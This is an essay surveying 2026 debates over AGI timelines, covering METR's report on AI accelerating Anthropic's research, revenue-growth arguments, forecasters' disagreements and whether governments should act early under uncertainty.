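Some arguments about moving the goalposts come from the vagueness of the word "AGI" rather than bad faith. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb through it, but once the mist thickens they cannot agree on when they entered. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord would use a stricter standard, but he thinks the question is now debatable.

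A numerical threshold does not always prevent disagreement about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work must be a plausible cause. Early in November, the company wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. (She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version.) METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a wide margin of error. Both descriptions are consistent with that estimate, so the company could keep saying "imminently" for some time without making a clearly false claim.

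### Do sceptics now have the burden of proof?

The writer Stefan Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that cautious people can no longer dismiss short timelines as speculation, which they had been able to do for years. He says he has some conservative instincts himself, meaning that he prefers clear trends to hunches and long chains of argument.

He recalls that a prominent attempt at an evidence-based forecast in 2020 was Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report. It compared projected computing power with estimates of how much the human brain uses, and put transformative AI at around 2052. But the date changed by decades depending on whether AI training was compared to a human lifetime of learning, the whole of evolution, or some other biological process, so a cautious reader had good reason not to rely on it.

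Schubert thinks the newer evidence relies on far fewer assumptions. METR measures what AI systems can do, so its results don't depend on a theory about brains, although its tasks are tidier than real work. The growth of AI companies' revenue is even simpler evidence. He grants that investors may be caught up in hype, but he finds it much less plausible that people who use AI every day are wrong about whether it is worth paying for. Very long timelines now require that growth to slow dramatically, and he thinks anyone who predicts a slowdown has to justify it.

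The longest reply came from Yarrow Bouchard, who thought the post fell short of its title. Bouchard argued that revenue growth is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with AI that is useful for particular jobs but never becomes general. Bouchard said most professional investors hold one of those two views, even though they have seen the same revenue figures. Bouchard also argued that extrapolating a trend requires an account of its cause, since extrapolating from a car's acceleration alone would eventually predict that the car will pass the speed of light.

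Another commenter, JoshYou, replied that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800% in 2025 and then tripled in a single quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year if it continued. Software companies' growth rates normally fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. JoshYou thought this ruled out AI being merely another technology on the scale of the internet or the smartphone, but did not think it proved that transformative AI was imminent. "Ruled out" seems too strong, since fast growth can still level off at the size those industries reached.

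Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, after several years of roughly tenfold growth. If that continued, by late 2029 it would exceed world output, which is a little over $100 trillion a year. So the growth has to slow, and Bouchard is right that a revenue chart cannot show when. But Schubert claims only that AI is on course to become a large share of the economy within a decade, which would still hold if growth slowed very sharply. If Anthropic's revenue merely doubled each year, it would reach about $6 trillion after seven years, or around 5% of current world output. Neither calculation shows that the AI producing this revenue would be general.

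Bouchard also attacked the METR graph, citing other critics. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had called it misguided to predict future AI from the graph, and Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thought it should not change anyone's beliefs at all. If Witkin is right, the graph cannot be used to test short timelines, because long time horizons are not evidence for them and disappointing ones would not have been evidence against them.

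Another commenter said that other groups had found horizons doubling about every four months on quite different tasks. Bouchard was unimpressed because one of those groups had copied METR's method, and because the study in a preprint from FutureTech, an MIT laboratory, gave full marks for any above-average work and included all the necessary information in the prompt. Peter Slattery, defending the laboratory, said that the preprint would almost certainly go to peer review but might take one or two years to appear. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. Bouchard suggested paying an outside expert $500 to $1,000 to review the preprint sooner if anyone's forecast depended on it, but doubted that anyone's did.

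Schubert dealt more briefly with evidence against his view. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, down from about 61% today. Schubert suspected that they had not fully imagined the scenario and had thought little about AI and growth. He called the fall in participation slight. Jacob Peacock replied that it would be large, because the American rate has stayed between about 58 and 67% since the 1940s and the pandemic lowered it by only about three points. Schubert and Peacock broadly agree about AI but disagree about whether a six-point fall is large, so a test that uses employment needs to state its threshold beforehand.

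### What people concluded from METR's November report

Some sceptics were at least partly persuaded by METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Others accepted the finding but disputed its implications.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, took the evidence as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but this cycle accelerates only if each round of improvement is large enough to make the next one faster, even without more computing power. AI research could therefore be fully automated early while AI still improves at a fairly steady pace.

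The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that most people with long timelines have never based their case on AI being unable to automate AI research. They doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything, because they think it requires data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. One could expect Anthropic's researchers to be going faster by now whether or not such a bottleneck exists, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and METR's report should not change anyone's mind about whether it exists.

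Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused as much of the acceleration as METR guessed. METR was clear that larger training runs explained little of it, but companies also use computing power for experiments, and he thought growth in that use was a likely cause. This matters for the forecast because AI's contribution to a doubling in speed is about 1.7x if it accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, but only about 1.4x if it accounts for half.

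Naam's objection, by contrast, starts with the benchmarks. He thinks they favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, and that forecasters should switch to the data companies now publish about their own work. He still credits the forecasters, saying that many of the predictions they made when no such data existed were "stunningly accurate". Better measurements could change Naam's forecast fairly quickly, but they would do much less to change Tadepalli's, because Tadepalli thinks people are measuring the wrong stage.

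### Is it a mistake to wait at all?

In Forethought's essay, Ord objects to treating timelines as a contest in which people pick a side and gloat whenever new evidence favours it. He argues that most of them should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates is assuming that hardly any other well-informed people see the question more clearly, when on average half of them should.

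Many of the forecasters' own distributions are very wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks a sensible policymaker would hear Kokotajlo's forecast as "no idea when it will happen", which he considers a better summary than "four years". Most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If 2027 passes quietly, Ord expects some of them to write off the whole field.

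Ord thinks a government minister who waits for better evidence because the date is so uncertain would be making a serious error. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be left. He compares such a minister to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts prepare for governments, describes the same dilemma between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until the evidence is good but acting late.

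An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will prevent $10 billion of harm if transformative AI arrives soon. If it waits a year, it will learn for certain whether AI is coming, but the same preparations will prevent only $4 billion of harm. The table gives the net benefit in billions of dollars.

| Choice | AI arrives soon | AI does not arrive soon | Average if the chance is 30% | Average if the chance is 5% |
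|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | +9 | −1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Wait a year, then prepare only if necessary | +3 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.15 |

With these numbers, preparing now is better whenever the chance is above one in seven. But if preparations made a year late still prevented $9 billion of harm, waiting would be better at any chance below 50%. The example makes waiting look better than it is, because a real government would still be uncertain after a year of evidence. The two camps can accept the same logic and still want different policies, because they start from different estimates. Ord thinks that the chance is substantial and that late preparations will be poor, whereas someone who puts the chance at a few per cent should usually wait.

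Ord wants governments and universities to give the early arrival of transformative AI more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. Many of them would say there is no time to write a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would probably be in time. Founding a research field or an organisation can take longer and have far more impact.

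Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, is less patient with forecasting. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and should now be working on solutions. She argues that a good plan does not depend on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032, and that anyone who has to change strategy after every new model has chosen a fragile one. She has seen people abandon promising projects because the benefits would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for quicker but worse ones. She thinks they treat the median forecast as a deadline, as if work done after it would count for nothing.

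One critic agreed with Elmore about medians but not about evidence. The critic replied that most people who will make the important decisions about AI do not share her view of the danger, and that careful forecasts have already helped get governments' attention. Elmore accepted that some people don't know what they need to know, but she doubted that timelines were a good way to teach them, because forecasts frighten people and invite quibbles about the details.

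Elmore's argument is convincing to people who already accept the danger and want a pause whatever the date. The AI Futures Project, for example, published its long-term plan and its proposals for slowing American AI development in July and August 2026, before its timelines shortened sharply. The November forecast made the group much more insistent but did not reverse its policy. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous, or that it will soon be powerful, would still need evidence for her plan.

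Acting early on a wrong forecast can also be expensive. Marcus complained in his November 2025 post that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy at enormous cost, around an idea that nobody had properly examined. He called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and thought it served as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe that AGI is imminent. He said the popular podcasts that influence the White House would not let him reply.

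Marcus may well be right that a frightening forecast attracts investment, but he did not name a law that rested on *AI 2027*, and he inferred the podcasts' influence himself. His complaint also applies to some responses much more than others. Money spent on data centres for an AGI that never comes is hard to recover, while a rule requiring companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research costs little and would be useful whether or not short timelines are right. Elmore and the investors Marcus worries about both take short timelines seriously but want opposite things.

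Observer objected to the question from a business point of view, calling the date of AGI "the wrong variable to organize around". It argued that even if AI stopped improving immediately, companies, schools and labour markets would still need more than a decade to absorb what already exists, and that only 10 to 15% of the eventual effect has been felt so far. The article does not explain that estimate. Its advice is reasonable for a firm deciding how to train junior staff, since AI already does much of the work that used to teach them. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to permit the next large training run.

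Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he wants plans that work whether or not it happens. In his review of the November forecasts, he called it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, and warned against any plan that needs more time than that. He was just as critical of plans that have no fallback if 2027 is uneventful.
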